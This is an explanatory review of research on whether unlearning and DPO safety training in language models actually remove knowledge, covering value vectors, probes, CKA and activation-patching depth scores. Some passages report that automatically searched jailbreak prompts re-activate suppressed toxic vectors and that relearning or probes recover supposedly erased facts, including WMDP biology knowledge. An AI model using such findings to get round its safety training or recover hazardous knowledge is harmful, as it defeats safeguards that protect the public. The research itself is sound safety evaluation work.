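Each layer of a transformer contains a block called an MLP, which seems to store much of the model's factual knowledge. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed *value vectors* $v_i$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Each value vector makes certain words more likely. The key vector $k_i$ determines which hidden states $x$ activate the value vector, and the coefficient $m_i$ measures how strongly they do. Training can therefore suppress a value vector's effect by changing its coefficient, without altering the vector itself.

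Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* that ordinary DPO does this to toxic language. Using GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to recognize toxic comments, and it was 94% accurate. They then found that the value vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe promoted insults and obscenities.

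DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic value vectors barely changed, but their coefficients fell because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the hidden state away from the regions that activate those vectors. Lee and colleagues could restore the original toxicity level by editing a few weights, so the vectors could still produce toxic text.

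### Concept vectors after NPO

DPO was never meant to erase toxicity, which is a style of writing. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu et al., 2025) tests whether methods meant to erase knowledge do any better. Its benchmark, ConceptVectors, consists of value vectors that each promote words about one subject. For the Harry Potter vector, the top words include "Harry", "wand" and pieces of "Hogwarts" and "Voldemort".

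To find such vectors, the researchers multiplied each value vector by the output layer's weights, which ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the vector promotes each word. GPT-4 rated how clearly the top words expressed a single concept, and the researchers checked the best candidates by hand. They then added random noise to each vector and kept it only if the model's answers changed for its concept but not for five others. This left 105 vectors in Llama-2-7B-chat and 180 in OLMo-7B.

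The table gives their results for Llama-2. The first column compares a vector's top 200 words before and after unlearning, where 1 means no change. The other two columns compare the model's answers after unlearning with its original answers.

| | Top words of the concept vector | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| NPO, KL term | 0.980 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
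| DPO | 0.983 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| MEMIT | 0.813 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Noise in the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

After NPO, all but one or two of the 200 words remained, although the model's answers changed a great deal. Its answers about unrelated concepts changed almost as much, so the unlearning was not very selective. MEMIT, which rewrites MLP weights in a few layers, changed the vectors more and did less damage elsewhere.

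An unchanged vector is weaker evidence than it seems that the knowledge remains, because short fine-tuning runs barely change any weights. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 125 updates can shift a weight by about 0.00125. If a typical weight is 0.02 and every weight shifts that far in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still 0.998. Hong and colleagues report 0.999 for NPO, but a training run of this size could hardly produce a much lower similarity even if it had removed the knowledge.

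Other weights must also hold part of the information, because answers about the concept still had an overlap of 0.53 after the vector was destroyed. Hong and colleagues treat changing the vector as necessary but not sufficient for removal. Whether it is necessary is debatable, since a stored vector is harmless if nothing can activate it.

They addressed this last point by measuring coefficients for ten concepts. DPO had lowered the average coefficient from 2.50 to 1.42. Jailbreak prompts found by an automatic search raised it to 2.92, higher than in the original model without such a prompt. The right input could therefore still activate the vectors, at least after DPO. They did not repeat this measurement for NPO.

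### Restoring one part at a time

An earlier paper by the same lead researcher, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024), tests function instead of similarity. The researchers made the same two models unlearn ten concepts each with DPO or gradient difference. They then restored parts of the original model, five layers at a time, and measured how much closer the logits came to the original ones, on a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (complete recovery).

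| Part restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 in any layers |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | above 0.3 in one model and 0.4 in the other |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients together | peak above 0.9 |

Restoring the value vectors did not recover the answers, so changes to those vectors did not cause the model to stop answering. This resolves the concern about cosine similarity. The high score for the coefficients is less informative. The original model computed them while processing the same question, so they already contain information about the answer. Inserting them just before the output would restore the answer even if the unlearned model could no longer retrieve it.

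The layers where a fact takes effect may not be the best ones to train when changing it. In *Behemoth* (2026), which uses entirely synthetic facts, copying activations between runs identified the best layers for ROME, a method that edits single facts, but not for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did the least damage when applied to the last layers.

### Comparing whole representations

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares the hidden states of the original and unlearned models on the same inputs. One of its measures, centered kernel alignment (CKA), shows how closely the pattern of similarities between inputs in one model matches the pattern in the other, and equals 1 if the two are identical. Another measures how far the average hidden state has moved in the plane of the two directions along which the original states vary most.

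Here, forgetting is *catastrophic* if the model also loses what it should retain, and *reversible* if brief training restores its performance on the forget set. The table shows Yi-6B's accuracy after 100 successive unlearning requests and after subsequent training on the forget set. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on forget data and 65.5% on retain data.

| Method and learning rate | Forget data | Retain data |
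|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| NPO, $5\times10^{-6}$ | 51.0 → 82.7 | 52.3 → 65.5 |
| NPO, $3\times10^{-5}$ | 37.8 → 57.0 | 37.9 → 45.6 |

The recovery on forget data is weak evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the model, because the training supplied that data again. The retain data provides better evidence. At the lower learning rate, accuracy on it returned to its old level even though the training included none of it, so the collapse had mostly suppressed that knowledge rather than erased it. At the higher rate, NPO did lasting damage to the model's knowledge of both the forget and retain data.

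Both gradient-ascent models appeared from their outputs to have collapsed. The average shift in their hidden states on forget data was 12 at the lower rate and 133 at the higher one, so this measurement could distinguish the reversible collapse from the irreversible one before any relearning. Xu and colleagues found only one candidate for forgetting that was irreversible without being catastrophic, a form of gradient difference that updates selected weights. Its forget accuracy fell to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5%, but the recovery was tested by training on unrelated data, which is a much weaker attack. Retain accuracy had also dropped by 14 points.

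Large shifts in a model's internal representations can reveal severe damage, but small shifts don't prove that a particular fact survived. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* tested several internal measures on 60 TOFU models, half of which had trained on the forget set. Given one model that had trained on it and one that hadn't, a score based on CKA ranked them correctly 65% of the time, when chance would be 50%. The forget set's answers about twenty authors are too small a part of what a model represents to change the overall pattern much.

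### Reading facts with a probe

Probes can test whether the facts themselves remain in a model's hidden states. Reisizadeh and colleagues, who also devised the leak@k test, trained a separate output layer for each of the model's layers to produce forget-set answers from its hidden states. They trained these probes on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, after NPO, SimNPO and most other methods, the probes recovered more forget-set information than the models' own answers contained. One MUSE question asks in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model 2000, but probes on layer 28 of both models gave the correct year, 2005.

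The main danger with such a test is that the probe learns the facts itself instead of finding them in the model. These probes are large, with about 131 million weights each for Llama-2-7B. Testing a probe on questions it wasn't trained on helps, but TOFU has twenty questions about each author, and a probe trained on sixteen of them may be able to predict the answers to the rest. Probing a retrained model would have measured this effect, but Reisizadeh and colleagues probed only the original and unlearned models.

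Simpler probes gave a more moderate result. *Representational Inertia* trained linear probes to read the correct option from the hidden states on WMDP's biology questions. Probes trained on shuffled answers scored between 0.23 and 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, so the probes could not make a model appear to retain knowledge it lacked.

| | Model's own accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
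|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| SimNPO | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The SimNPO model kept about half of the original model's advantage over guessing in its answers and about two thirds in its hidden states, as measured by a probe. Some knowledge therefore remained in the hidden states without showing in the answers, but most of what the probe found showed in both. The probe found less than it did in the original model, which suggests that SimNPO did more than disconnect the knowledge from the output.

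If a probe can find the facts, unlearning can also train against it. Reisizadeh and colleagues add a term to NPO that rewards the model when the best available probe fails:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}.$$

On MUSE's news articles, this lowered verbatim memory from 41.5 to 26.8 and knowledge memory from 50.1 to 45.3, both measured after relearning. It had little effect on sampled answers. According to the paper's introduction, TOFU leakage over 64 samples fell by 82.7%, but the results list 73.7 for the new method and 75.9 for NPO.

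The method also lowered a score for detecting training data to −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3 and −7 for the other methods. The paper treats lower scores as better, but one this extreme probably reveals that someone has altered the model. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* found that a simple classifier can often recognize unlearned models from their outputs, even on unrelated prompts, and traced the signs to the models' internal activations.

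### A comparison with the retrained model

*Activation patching* copies hidden states from one model into another. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* uses it to supply the control that most of these experiments lack. At one layer $l$ of the original model, the method replaces the hidden states from which the model predicts the key words of an answer. With states from the retrained model, the log-probability of those words falls by $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$, because the retrained model never learned the fact. With states from the unlearned model, it falls by $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$. The unlearning depth score is the weighted average

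$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\cdot \min\!\big(1,\max(0,\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ret}})\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}},$$

taken over the layers where $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ is not negligible. A score of 1 means that the fact is as absent as in the retrained model, and 0 means that it is intact.

In one example, the model had unlearned with IDK-DPO and the key words were "historical fiction". At layer 13, states from the retrained model lowered the log-probability by 1.30 and states from the unlearned model by only 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.21, so the fact was largely intact.

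An older technique, the *logit lens*, gave the opposite result. It applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate hidden state to find the likely words, and it scored the erasure in the same example at 0.80. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the information so that the output layer could no longer decode it, although the original model's remaining layers still could. This makes some claims of removal doubtful. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, relies on the logit lens to conclude that unlearning at layers 9 and 16 removes knowledge that unlearning at layer 30 leaves in place.

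The depth score correctly ranked models trained with and without the forget set 97% of the time, and a cut-off of 0.77 best separated the two groups. These scores are from TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B, using settings chosen based on forgetting, privacy and utility.

| Method | Depth score |
|---|---|
| AltPO | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| IDK-DPO | 0.69 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 |
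| IDK fine-tuning | 0.25 |

NPO moved the model more than halfway toward the retrained model, which is hard to reconcile with the view that NPO changes only the output. When settings were also chosen for their depth score, NPO's best learning rate rose from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ and NPO's score rose to about 0.82, above the cut-off. The ranking of the methods therefore depends partly on tuning.

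IDK fine-tuning left most facts almost untouched. In one such model, yes-or-no questions scored 0.62, but names, book titles and biographical details scored below 0.05. The paper suggests this is because "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a book title.

The score stops at 1, so it cannot show that a model knows less than the retrained one. A low score shows only that the original model's later layers can use the information that remains, and an attacker who had the original model would not need the unlearned one. It does not show whether the unlearned model could use that information after some repair. All of these models had also learned the facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's experiments suggest that such knowledge is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.
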